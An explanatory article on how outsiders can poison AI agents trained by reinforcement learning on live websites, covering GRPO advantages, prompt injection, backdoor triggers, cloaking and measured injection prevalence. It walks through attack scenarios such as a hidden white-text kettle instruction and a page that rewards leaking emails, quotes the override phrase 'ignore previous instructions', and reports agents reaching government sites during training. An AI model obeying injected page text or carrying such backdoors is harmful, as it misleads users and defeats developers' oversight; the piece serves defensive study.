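# Live websites as a route for poisoning agents during reinforcement learning

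## How agents learn from websites, and what poisoning means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of this training takes place on the open web, where shops, forums, newspapers and individuals own the pages and can change them at any time. Environment poisoning means changing a model's learned behaviour by altering the environment it trains in. The person doing this may be an outsider who controls content the agent encounters in training but has no access to the developer's data, code or weights.

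In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to imitate existing documents by predicting the next word. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates the weakness of imitation with experiments that Stephane Ross ran around 2009 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Ross recorded himself playing a racing game and trained a neural network to press the buttons he would have pressed. The car drove correctly for a few seconds and then drifted off the track. Because Ross stayed near the middle of the road, his recordings held few examples of recovering from a mistake. Each error put the network in a less familiar situation, which made another error more likely. The article suggests that the same thing may have happened to BabyAGI and AutoGPT, two 2023 projects that ran GPT-4 in a loop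 and lost their way on long tasks. During 2024, AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on the phases after pretraining, many of which use reinforcement learning.

### One training step

An agent may need to search to answer a question such as how much longer the main span of the Humber Bridge is than that of the Forth Road Bridge. The agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) is a convenient example because its designers gave it only one tool, which accepts up to three search queries at a time and returns cleaned passages of text from relevant documents. The agent keeps searching and reasoning until it gives a final answer or runs out of steps.

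The model being trained is usually called the policy, because it works as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has read so far. Here the first action might be two queries, one for each bridge. The environment then returns an observation, which is whatever it shows the agent after an action. In this case the observation is a set of passages, some giving the length of the main span and others the length of the whole bridge. The second action is a query to check which lengths are main spans. The second observation gives main spans of 1,410 and 1,006 metres, and the last action is the answer, 404 metres. The full sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory. A grader compares the answer with a stored one but doesn't score the earlier steps. It gives a single score at the end, called an outcome reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

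A single score says little about whether the attempt was good for this policy on this question. The training program therefore runs the same question several times, say eight, with some randomness in the policy's choice of words so that the attempts differ. Suppose that two attempts reach 404 metres and six subtract the wrong lengths. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same task, then computes an advantage for each one:

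advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Subtracting the mean compares an attempt with the other attempts at the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses that difference in units of the group's spread, so a rare success counts for more than a common one.

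| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last row implies that if the policy always succeeds or always fails at a question, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning. Such questions are the "zero-variance queries" in the title of the paper on agentic search. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.

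The last step is to change the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine how probable each next word is. For each piece of text that the policy wrote in an attempt, the program calculates the small change in the weights that would make that text more probable, and multiplies it by the attempt's advantage. It then adds up the results over all attempts. An attempt's actions become more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers usually leave search results out of this sum because the policy did not write them. When they do, the text of a web page affects the weights only through the actions that followed it.

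The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if one of the two successful attempts included a pointless query about the Severn Bridge, the update makes that query more likely too. Over thousands of tasks, the effects of such steps tend to cancel out, because the steps appear in failures about as often as in successes. But a step that regularly accompanies success becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to it.

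This recipe is common. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) lists GRPO among the training methods of three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R1-Searcher. All three used an outcome reward, and the last two added a reward for putting the answer in the required format.

### Imitating a stronger agent

The second common way of learning from the web is trace collection, a form of imitation. A developer lets a capable agent act in an environment, records its trajectories, and trains another model to reproduce the actions in every trajectory the developer keeps. The learner makes no attempts of its own at this stage, so there is no group of attempts to compare and no advantage to calculate.

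*Towards internet scale training for agents* describes a pipeline that sent agents based on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to 150,000 websites, where they solved 16.7% of their tasks. Models trained on human demonstrations alone failed to generalize to diverse real sites. Adding the agents' data improved generalization by 149.0% for models trained on the WebLINX demonstrations and by 156.3% for those trained on Mind2Web. Because about five in six attempts failed, a developer who trained a model to imitate every trace would mostly teach it to fail. Sorting good traces from bad therefore plays much the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning, and anyone who gets a bad trace past the sorting influences the model. That model may never have loaded the page behind the bad trace, since the collecting agent visited it instead.

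Developers can combine the two methods, with imitation first and trial and error afterwards. The survey calls the imitation phase a "cold start" and reports that Search-R1, ReSearch and R1-Searcher did without it. But Issa Fulford of OpenAI said, in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, that the model must already be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning starts. One reason, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that a policy that fails every time has no successes to learn from.

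### Live, recorded and simulated environments

Both methods need an environment, and there are three kinds. A live environment consists of real websites, repositories or services as they are at the moment of training. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trained its policy in one, using real web searches throughout. An agent that attempts the same question twice, an hour apart, can therefore see different pages.

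A recorded copy, or snapshot, is stored web content that the developer serves to the agent in place of the live site. During training, the agent with the single search tool searched ClueWeb22, a stored collection of web pages. Its designers used live search only to test whether the skill carried over.

A simulated environment is a built replica of a site, or a model that generates pages or search results. In ZeroSearch, a 2025 search agent, a second language model writes the search results in place of a search engine. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) divides search agents in much the same way, listing ZeroSearch, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher as static or simulated, and DeepResearcher, ASearcher and WebSailor as live.

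Researchers have faced this choice since the first web agents that worked with a keyboard and mouse. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform for agents that "complete tasks on the Internet", but the agents trained on offline approximations of websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated on real websites how to answer them. The researchers cached the HTTP traffic, which is the requests and replies that pass between a browser and a site, and built the approximations from it. They did this because the web changes and experiments have to be repeatable. They then trained agents both by imitating the demonstrations and by reinforcement learning. The computer-use part of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which was codenamed "World of Bits 2" according to The Decoder, is a direct descendant of this work.

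A recording of a website still contains any edits an outsider made before it was copied, though it excludes later ones. In its help text for offline search in ChatGPT, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI warns that indexed or cached content can still contain "malicious instructions". The warning is about a product in use, but it applies equally to agents in training.

### Injection, poisoning and backdoors

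Three terms for attacks on agents are easy to confuse, but one example can separate them. A shopping agent is asked to find the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and put it in the basket. The seller of a more expensive kettle adds an instruction to the product page, in white text on a white background, that shopping assistants must choose this model. Human visitors don't notice it, but an agent that reads the page's text receives it along with the price and capacity. The page is now a hostile page, a term that covers any page, file or tool output that an outsider has written or altered to influence an agent.

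Suppose first that the agent is already trained and is shopping for a customer. It treats the line as an instruction and buys the more expensive kettle. This is **prompt injection**, in which an agent treats text in an observation as an instruction, to the attacker's benefit. The customer loses money, but the agent's weights do not change. A customer whose search never leads to that page still gets the right kettle, and the attack ends once the shop deletes the line.

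Now suppose the agent loads the same page during training. If attempts that obey the line score higher than those that ignore it, the update makes obedience more likely, and the agent keeps the habit in shops the seller has never touched. This is called **environment poisoning**, and deleting the line afterwards does not undo it because the change is in the weights.

Injection in training does not always lead to poisoning. If all eight attempts obey the injected line and score 0 for choosing the wrong kettle, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Poisoning also does not require an injected instruction. The seller could put a false "lowest price" badge on the page. If the grader also relied on the badge, the policy would learn to trust unreliable badges rather than to follow injected instructions.

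A **backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, called the trigger. The poisoned shopping agent might choose the cheapest suitable kettle every time, except when a listing contains the words "harbour-grey finish", in which case it buys that item at any price. A developer who tests the agent on a thousand ordinary listings will find nothing wrong. Poisoning can also make an agent prefer one brand in general. That is not a backdoor, because it needs no trigger, and ordinary tests are more likely to catch it. An employee or a doctored dataset can also introduce a backdoor, without any hostile web page.

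### What developers have said about live training

Academic groups generally state which environment they used. Companies have said much less about their commercial models. According to *MMSearch-R1* (2025), an academic paper on search agents, OpenAI reported that it trained its Deep Research model, which searches the web and writes reports, by end-to-end reinforcement learning. OpenAI staff described ChatGPT agent's training more fully in the interview quoted by The Decoder. Casey Chu said that they give the model its tools, "lock it in a room" and let it experiment. Edward Sun said that training works as long as someone can grade the result. The training ran across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, but it is unclear from the interview whether the browsers on those machines opened live websites. The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*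 lists the training data and methods for GPT-5.6, a later family of models, as undisclosed.

Incidents in 2026 produced clearer evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, says that OpenAI had paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, so such runs must have existed. In September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of a review of its agents' "use of internet access during training and evaluation" (quoted in Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Mint's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, meddled with multiple US government websites*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that the agents visited government sites during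 training runs in which they had to answer questions, many of which required information from those sites. OpenAI explained that its models often turn to government websites as "authoritative sources of public information". The task was therefore the same kind as the one about the bridges, carried out on live pages.

By October 2026, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models "with no internet access", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*, Anthropic announced a restriction that month for internal evaluations, but did not describe its training arrangements.

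These announcements are mostly about what an agent might do to websites. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that internet access is useful for teaching a model to browse but gives a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, the chance to affect systems outside the company's control. In poisoning, the website affects the agent. The disclosures establish only the first condition for this, that commercial models have read live pages during training. They do not give the number of pages, the share from any one site, or the checks, if any, applied to pages before they reached the policy.

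## Listing who can change what the agent reads

OpenAI's disclosures show that its models have read live pages in training, but not who else could have edited those pages. Anyone deciding whether a training run may access the web first needs a list of who could change the pages it reads. For each possible editor, the list should include how much money or effort a change would take and which part of the training it could affect.

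There are three such parts. The first is the agent's observations, which the kettle seller changed by adding white text to a product page. The second is the effects of the agent's actions. A shop's owner decides what the "add to basket" button does, and could make it add a different kettle from the one on the page. The third is the tasks themselves, if the developer takes them from live content. The crowdworkers in *World of Bits* demonstrated their answers on real websites, so a false price on one of those sites could have become part of a demonstration. (If the grader reads the same pages, their owners may also gain some influence over the reward.)

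### Seven channels

| Channel | Who can write | Cost | What a change can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | Anyone who can push a page up the results | High for popular searches, low for obscure ones | Which pages and snippets the agent sees |
| Ordinary pages | The site's owner and staff | Almost nothing | Observations, effects of clicks and forms, tasks written from the page |
| User posts on trusted sites | Any account holder whose post survives moderation | A free account and a few minutes | Observations, tasks written from the post |
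| Lapsed domains | Whoever registers the name next | Usually a small yearly fee | Everything the former owner could change |
| Repository text and packages | Maintainers, package authors and, for bug reports, almost anyone | A free account, or the work of publishing a package | Observations, results of commands, tasks taken from bug reports |
| Public services such as chatbots and forums | The operator and, on a forum, other users | A free account, or the cost of running the service | Replies to the agent, and so both observations and effects |
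| Content left by other agents | Any agent that can post or edit, and whoever influences it | Almost nothing | Observations and anything the agents share |

Search ranking is often the most expensive of these because many businesses compete for the same positions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) puts the search optimization industry at more than $80 billion a year. Even so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two criminal campaigns whose operators hid instructions for agents in their sites and pushed those sites up the search results. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

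Registering a lapsed domain is a cheaper way to take over a site's visitors. When an owner stops paying for a web address, somebody else can register it, and old links will still lead there. A developer using a list of training websites compiled a year earlier would also keep sending agents to that address. The pipeline in *Towards internet scale training for agents* used 150,000 sites, and some addresses on a list that long will probably change hands during a long project.

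Outsiders can take advantage of a popular page's search ranking by posting on it. *Phishing for Agents*, a newsletter item, summarizes a test of this by Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University on commercial agents, including Anthropic's Computer Use. The researchers wrote Reddit posts about where to buy a particular shoe, with a link to a site they controlled. The agents found the posts, followed the link and obeyed the instructions on the site. Each agent gave away credit card details in 10 out of 10 trials. This was prompt injection against agents that were already trained, but an agent in training could reach a hostile page the same way.

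Blocking an agent from loading a site's pages does not necessarily stop the site's users from changing what the agent reads, because search results may still include snippets of those pages. Reddit refuses simple automated requests, so the three open-source research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested normally received only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The researchers intercepted the search results and, in one page's snippet per topic, inserted about 13 words recommending a fictional product or business. When an agent received the altered snippet, the fictional name appeared in 38–51% of its reports.

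On many code repositories, anyone with an account can file a bug report, but changing the code requires a maintainer's approval. Packages, the ready-made software that a coding agent downloads during a task, can do more than text because installing or using one can run its author's code on the agent's machine. That code could change files or the output of a test. Text alone can also do harm if the agent has enough authority. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a hypothetical attack in which a repository contains an instruction to start a second agent as a "critic", using a prompt that the attacker supplies. The critic then votes to approve malicious code.

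When a service replies to the agent, an outsider can adapt the reply to what the agent has just written. Some site owners already test for agents in this way. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found forms, forums, support chats and sign-up pages that ask any AI to include a certain phrase in its response. An agent that complies reveals that it is an AI, and the site may then reject a form it would have accepted from a person.

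The last channel is easy to overlook because the writer may be part of the training run. If one of eight attempts at a task posts a question on a forum or edits a wiki, the other seven can read what it wrote, so an outsider who influences one attempt may reach the rest. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which a prompt in an email copied itself from one AI assistant to the next and leaked confidential data on the way.

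### Checking the list against *AI Agent Traps*

*AI Agent Traps* sorts attacks into six classes by what they target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the interaction of many agents, and the human overseer. These classes do not correspond to particular channels. A Reddit comment could contain a hidden command, a slanted review or a request for private data, which belong to three different classes, but the same person could write any of them with the same effort. The taxonomy therefore helps a reviewer decide what to look for on a page, but does not identify who could have put it there.

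The table has two gaps. First, it leaves out the other companies from which many sites load images, fonts, scripts and adverts. These companies can also change what the agent reads. The paper describes instructions encoded in the pixels of an image, and font files that make a page display different characters from the ones the agent reads. Second, the table doesn't account for an attacker who splits an instruction into harmless fragments and places them in separate sources, so that it works only when agents combine them. A reviewer who checks one page at a time would pass every fragment, so it is better to group pages by who controls them than to treat each page as a separate writer. The paper describes these split attacks as more theoretical than hidden commands.

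Environment poisoning is closest to a subclass called "contextual learning traps", in which an attacker corrupts the examples or rewards that an agent learns from. But much of the evidence on this subclass concerns models that pick up a pattern from their prompt while their weights stay fixed. The subclass also includes attacks on reinforcement learning, such as when people give dishonest feedback on a model's answers. Those people control the feedback directly, while the owner of a web page usually doesn't.

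### Pages that only agents receive

Having people look at the pages won't deal with all these writers, because a site can use cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to some visitors and a different version to others. The server can recognise an agent from traces of the software that automates the browser, the network address the request comes from, and behaviour such as the timing of clicks. It then sends the agent a page that looks the same as the ordinary one but contains extra instructions.

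Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog built a site of this kind on an internal network. According to Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents*, he tested it on agents powered by Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded on all three. The demonstration shows that cloaking takes little work to set up. It was small and used a site designed for the purpose, so it does not show how often real sites use cloaking.

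Agents in training may be easier to recognise than agents in use. A company that runs the same browser on thousands of virtual machines may send every request from a few blocks of network addresses, with nearly identical settings. If the kettle seller recognises those addresses, it can show the agent an altered listing and everyone else an ordinary one. A reviewer who notices in the log that the agent bought the expensive kettle, and opens the page from an office computer, would see the ordinary listing and reasonably conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

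The remedy is to save exactly what the server sent to the agent, along with the trajectory, and to review that copy instead of visiting the page again. Fetching the page again from a home connection can also help, but legitimate sites also vary their prices, adverts and language between visitors, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. Zychlinski suggests making agents' browsers look more like people's, and running crawlers or decoy agents that search for cloaked pages.

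Site owners also send special pages to machines for defensive reasons. In a 2026 survey of the public web, Google found a site with a hidden instruction that directed AI readers to another page, which streamed text without end. Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to deliver and protect their pages, introduced a gentler version called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. It leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules into a maze of AI-generated pages. Cloudflare filled these pages with accurate scientific facts unrelated to the site, to waste crawlers' time without spreading falsehoods. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is openly hostile. Its organisers ask website owners to feed AI crawlers code with subtle errors, to damage the models that learn from it.

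These defences mostly target crawlers that collect text for pretraining, but an agent may run into them too. A maze of irrelevant pages would waste some of the agent's page loads and perhaps make it fail the task. Faulty code is a greater concern if the tests miss the fault, because an attempt that copied the code would then count as a success.

### How much hostile content is already there

Khodayari and colleagues made the most careful count. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches, since many come from tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

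That is about eight pages in a million. A training run that loaded 1.6 million pages at random from this archive would load about 13 of them. Real agents do not choose pages at random, and the study found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites than among less popular ones. However, the study searched only for known phrases, mostly in English, and could not detect cloaking or access most pages behind a login. It also did not count false statements that contain no instruction to an AI, such as a fake "lowest price" badge or a made-up restaurant recommendation.

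Site operators wrote 81% of the confirmed injections. Another 18% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements to a larger platform, and only 2% came from comments and similar user posts. Comments may still be unsafe, because someone promoting a product can write an ordinary sentence that no list of suspicious phrases would catch.

Whether an agent reads an injection also depends on how its browser tool presents the page. The researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. When they visited the pages in January 2026, the injections broke down as follows.

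| Where the injection was | Number |
|---|---|
| In parts of the response that a browser does not display, such as comments and HTTP headers | 10,779 |
| In the body of the page, but concealed by its styling | 2,703 |
| In the body and visible to people | 236 |
| Gone by January 2026 | 1,583 |
| On pages that would not load | 86 |

An agent that works only from screenshots would have seen at most the 236 visible injections. A tool that extracts plain text from the page's code can also pass on many of the hidden ones, which then look like normal sentences. The researchers gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text, but in only 1.1% with HTML, which holds clues that the text was hidden. Part of that difference arose because the HTML was often too long, and about a fifth of those trials ended in an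 error.

Most of the authors of these injections wanted to disrupt AI systems or keep them away. In the combined set, 8,894 injections aimed to disrupt a system, usually by making it produce rubbish, and the most common template requests random numbers. A further 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to detect bots. The 1,521 that promoted a product, source or person are the closest to the kettle example. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. (An injection could have more than one purpose.)

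Many injections stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. But about a third of the injections in page bodies were gone three months after the October crawl, so a developer who investigates after a run may not find what the agent read.

Malicious injection appears to be growing. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although its report gives no absolute numbers. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Others have seen more organised work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the security company Forcepoint found ten payloads on live pages, with aims that included financial fraud and stealing access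 keys. Several domains shared templates, which Forcepoint's researchers took as a sign of "organized tooling", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first observed case of a page designed to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42's report itself opens with a request that AI readers not follow the commands below, which shows why simple phrase searches produce so many false alarms.

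Explicit injections are rare, but pages where a stranger could place one are common. Zhang and colleagues gave 176 questions to three research agents and recorded the addresses they retrieved. Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and five other platforms for user content made up 16.7% of the addresses for Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. The often-repeated figure of 17 to 23% comes from these results.

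The share may be much lower for history or chemistry questions, because the researchers deliberately chose topics on which people seek advice from one another, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Strangers also can't change everything on these platforms. For example, they can comment under a YouTube video but can't change the video. These platforms supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports by Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 citations by OpenAI Deep Research. The OpenAI system may have retrieved more of this content than it cited, since citations are only part of what an agent reads.

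### Estimating exposure

None of these figures says how often a particular outsider's content would reach a particular policy. For that a developer needs the exposure, which is the number or share of page loads that come from content the outsider controls. Take a run with 20,000 tasks, 8 attempts at each task and 10 page loads in each attempt:

20,000 × 8 × 10 = 1,600,000 page loads

A site with 0.01% of these loads would be read 160 times, or 480 times if the developer went through the tasks three times. Reddit supplied about 12% of the addresses that each of the three research agents retrieved, which would be roughly 190,000 loads in this run. Reddit's owner could alter all of them, but a single user could alter only the threads that accept their posts.

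The total of 160 loads is not enough to judge the risk, which also depends on how the loads are spread across tasks. At one extreme, each of the eight attempts at 20 tasks loads the site once. At the other, only one of the eight attempts at each of 160 tasks loads it.

| | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Loads of the site | 160 | 160 |
| Tasks affected | 20 (0.1%) | 160 (0.8%) |
| Attempts per affected task that read it | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
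| Chance that a review of 200 random tasks, with all their attempts, includes an affected one | 18% | 80% |

Under GRPO, the two cases can affect the policy differently. In the concentrated case, all eight attempts have read the hostile page, so the page has an effect only when some attempts obey it, others don't, and their scores differ. In the spread-out case, one attempt that read the page is compared with seven that did not. That attempt's advantage would be +2.65 if obeying the page made it the only success, and −2.65 if obeying made it the only failure.

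The variety of the tasks also matters. A habit rewarded in 160 unrelated tasks is more likely to become general than one rewarded in 20 similar tasks, which may stay limited to their subject. But an outsider with a narrow aim may prefer to reach a few similar tasks. A seller who cares only about kettles gains little from reaching tasks about bridges, and a review of random tasks is less likely to find a page that only a few tasks read.

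An outsider can also easily get many reads from a single page. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most useful page on each topic reached 57–76% of an agent's runs on average. At that rate, and counting a search snippet as a page load, one comment on a well-placed thread could get 160 reads from only about 26 to 35 tasks on one topic. Results varied widely by topic. Threads about cancelling an Xfinity subscription came up repeatedly, while questions about weight-loss supplements led to almost no recurring user pages. The researchers also chose their targets from the agents' logs, whereas a real outsider would have to guess the topics of the training tasks and try likely searches to find the right page.

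A short trial run gives only a rough idea of these numbers. A thousand attempts produce 10,000 page loads, so a site with a 0.01% share would appear once on average. If its loads were scattered at random, there would be a 37% chance of not seeing it at all, and the chance is higher if they cluster on a few tasks. The developer therefore has to log the full run. For each site, the log should include the number of loads, the tasks they belong to, and the number of attempts at each task in which the agent read the site.

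## Following a hostile page into the model's weights

A log of page loads shows how often the policy read an outsider's text, but reading alone does not change the model. Four steps have to happen in order. First, the page enters the policy's context, which is all the text the model uses to choose its next words. Second, the policy acts on the page. Third, the grader scores the attempt. Fourth, the training program uses the score to make the action more or less likely. The outsider usually controls only the first step. The rest depend on the policy, the task and the grader, so the attack can fail or even backfire.

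### From the page to the update

A search agent's attempt is one long text that strings together the task, the policy's own writing and the retrieved pages. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts markers around the retrieved passages so that a program can tell them from the policy's writing. The markers do not prevent the policy from obeying an instruction inside a retrieved passage.

The hostile part of a page can be small. Besides adding 13 words of advertising to search snippets, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads with a median length of about 1,000 words. The text added to the threads made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but when it reached an agent, the fictional name appeared in 30–53% of the reports, depending on the agent.

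Suppose the policy obeys the seller's hidden line in the kettle listing about half of the time. In a typical group of eight attempts, it puts the seller's kettle in the basket four times and buys the cheapest suitable one four times. Scoring and updating then work as they did for the question about the bridges, except that Jin and colleagues restrict the update in two ways. They limit how far a single update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), and they penalize the policy for drifting away from a reference model. A page that the policy reads once can therefore change it only slightly.

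### Loss masking

Training programs usually leave retrieved text out of the update, a practice called loss masking. The program multiplies each retrieved token's contribution to the loss by 0 and the contribution of each token the policy wrote by 1.

Without the mask, the program would treat the page as if the policy had written it. Suppose that only one of the eight attempts in a group succeeds, and only that attempt reads the kettle listing. Every word on the listing would get an advantage of +2.65, and the policy would become more likely to write the seller's line itself. (If all eight attempts read the listing, the positive and negative advantages would largely cancel out.) The mask stops the policy from learning to imitate the page, but the page is still in the context for the action, so the update changes how likely the policy is to buy this kettle after reading a line like that one.

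Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without it. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates advantages with a second model instead of comparing a group of attempts. On average across seven sets of questions, 43.1% of the model's answers exactly matched the stored ones when it was trained with the mask, compared with 34.3% without it. The mask improved results on every set, by 6 to 13 percentage points.

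This is one comparison on one model, and the agent searched a stored copy of Wikipedia that nobody had tampered with. It does not measure protection against hostile pages, but it shows that masking makes search agents better at their task. That gives developers a reason to use masking even if they have never thought about security. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, and *MaskSearch* (2025) does so in both imitation and reinforcement learning.

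The mask depends on who wrote a token, so it does not cover outside text that the policy repeats. In *R-Search* (2025), the policy writes down evidence from the documents it retrieves. *R-Search* masks the documents but trains on the evidence, so that the model gets better at selecting and using facts. If the policy copies a seller's false claim into this evidence and then succeeds, the update makes the policy more likely to write that claim again. The same applies to any agent that quotes pages while it reasons.

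### Four groups of eight attempts

Whether the policy learns to obey a hostile page depends on how obedience relates to the reward. The table shows four constructed groups, each with eight attempts in which the agent reads the same page.

| | Scores of attempts that obeyed | Scores of attempts that ignored it | Average advantage, obeyed | Average advantage, ignored | Obedience becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
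| (a) Obeying spoils the task | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | +1 | Less likely |
| (b) Obeying makes no difference | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No more or less likely on average |
| (c) Obeying helps | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.77 | −0.77 | More likely |
| (d) All eight obey and score alike | Eight equal scores | None | 0 | – | No more or less likely |

When obeying the page helps, five of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of +0.77 and each failure has −1.29. The four attempts that obeyed all succeed, so their average advantage is +0.77. Of the four that ignored the page, one succeeds and three fail, so their average is −0.77.

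If obedience is a single yes-or-no choice, a short formula covers all four groups. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the sum for the attempts that obeyed measures the net push towards obedience. That sum equals

push = (obeyed × ignored ÷ 8) × (success rate if obeyed − success rate if ignored) ÷ standard deviation

where "obeyed" and "ignored" are numbers of attempts. The push is −4 when obeying spoils the task, +3.1 when it helps, and 0 when it makes no difference. When every attempt scores the same, the standard deviation is zero too, and the training program sets the push to 0. The formula leaves out the two brakes.

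The first bracket is largest when half of the attempts obey the page, and zero when all or none do. The policy therefore learns as little from a page it always obeys as from one it never obeys. This can also make obeying a fixed habit. If obeying raises the reward, each update makes it more common, until almost every attempt obeys and the advantages shrink to zero. Nothing in these groups then pushes the policy back, because no attempt ignores the page and so there is no other reward to compare.

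An agent that obeys the line in the kettle listing fails its task, because the grader checks its answer against the cheapest kettle. Training therefore makes the policy more resistant to the line. *MetaResearcher* (2026) relies on this effect when it injects adversarial information during training.

Luck can also produce a push in a single group. Suppose attempts succeed half the time whether or not they obey. If four attempts obey and four don't, those that obey will do better by chance in about 36% of groups and worse in another 36%. These effects mostly cancel over many tasks. Over 20 tasks, the typical net push from chance is about 7 in either direction, while 20 groups where obeying really helps would add up to 62. An outsider who wants to teach the policy something therefore needs a reliable link between obedience and success.

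### How obeying can help

Somebody who controls the reward can create this link directly. In *Bait* (2026), the attacker uses a model-training service and supplies it with a harmful reward function. The owner of a web page doesn't control the reward, but can decide what happens after each action. Suppose the kettle seller hides the capacity of every kettle in the shop until the visitor enters an email address. When the agent gives away the customer's address, it sees the capacities and chooses correctly; otherwise it has to guess. The policy therefore learns to give personal details to strangers, even though the grader rewards only correct purchases.

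*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) offers some experimental support. In its attack, called Daze, the attacker implants a backdoor without seeing or altering the rewards, by changing only what the agent observes and what its actions lead to. The agents tested included a small simulated robot but no language models. The attacker also controlled the whole simulator, which is much more power than the owner of one website has, so the result does not show that a few web pages would be enough.

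*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". In other training methods, people compare pairs of answers, and an attacker can contribute dishonest comparisons. GRPO with an automatic grader uses no such comparisons. The paper makes an exception for training in which untrusted computers generate the attempts. Training on live websites should be another exception, because the developer's own computers may generate every attempt and still read an outsider's text. Automatic grading also does not protect against hostile tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a small amount of poisoned data to a training set with automatically checked answers was enough to implant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training.

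### Imitating only the successes

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning give different results when obeying the page does not affect success. Two of the four attempts that obeyed succeeded, as did two of the four that ignored the page. If a developer keeps only the four successful traces, half of them contain the harmful step. A model trained to imitate them will tend to take that step about half of the time when it reads a similar page, even if it rarely did so before. Reinforcement learning on the same eight attempts would produce no change on average.

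The difference arises because the developer discards the failed attempts before imitation training. In reinforcement learning, the two attempts that obeyed and failed cancel out the two that obeyed and succeeded. Without those failures, nothing counteracts the harmful step.

| | Traces kept | Kept traces with the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying spoils the task | 4 | 0% |
| Obeying makes no difference | 4 | 50% |
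| Obeying helps | 5 | 80% |
| All eight obey and succeed | 8 | 100% |
| All eight obey and fail | 0 | – |

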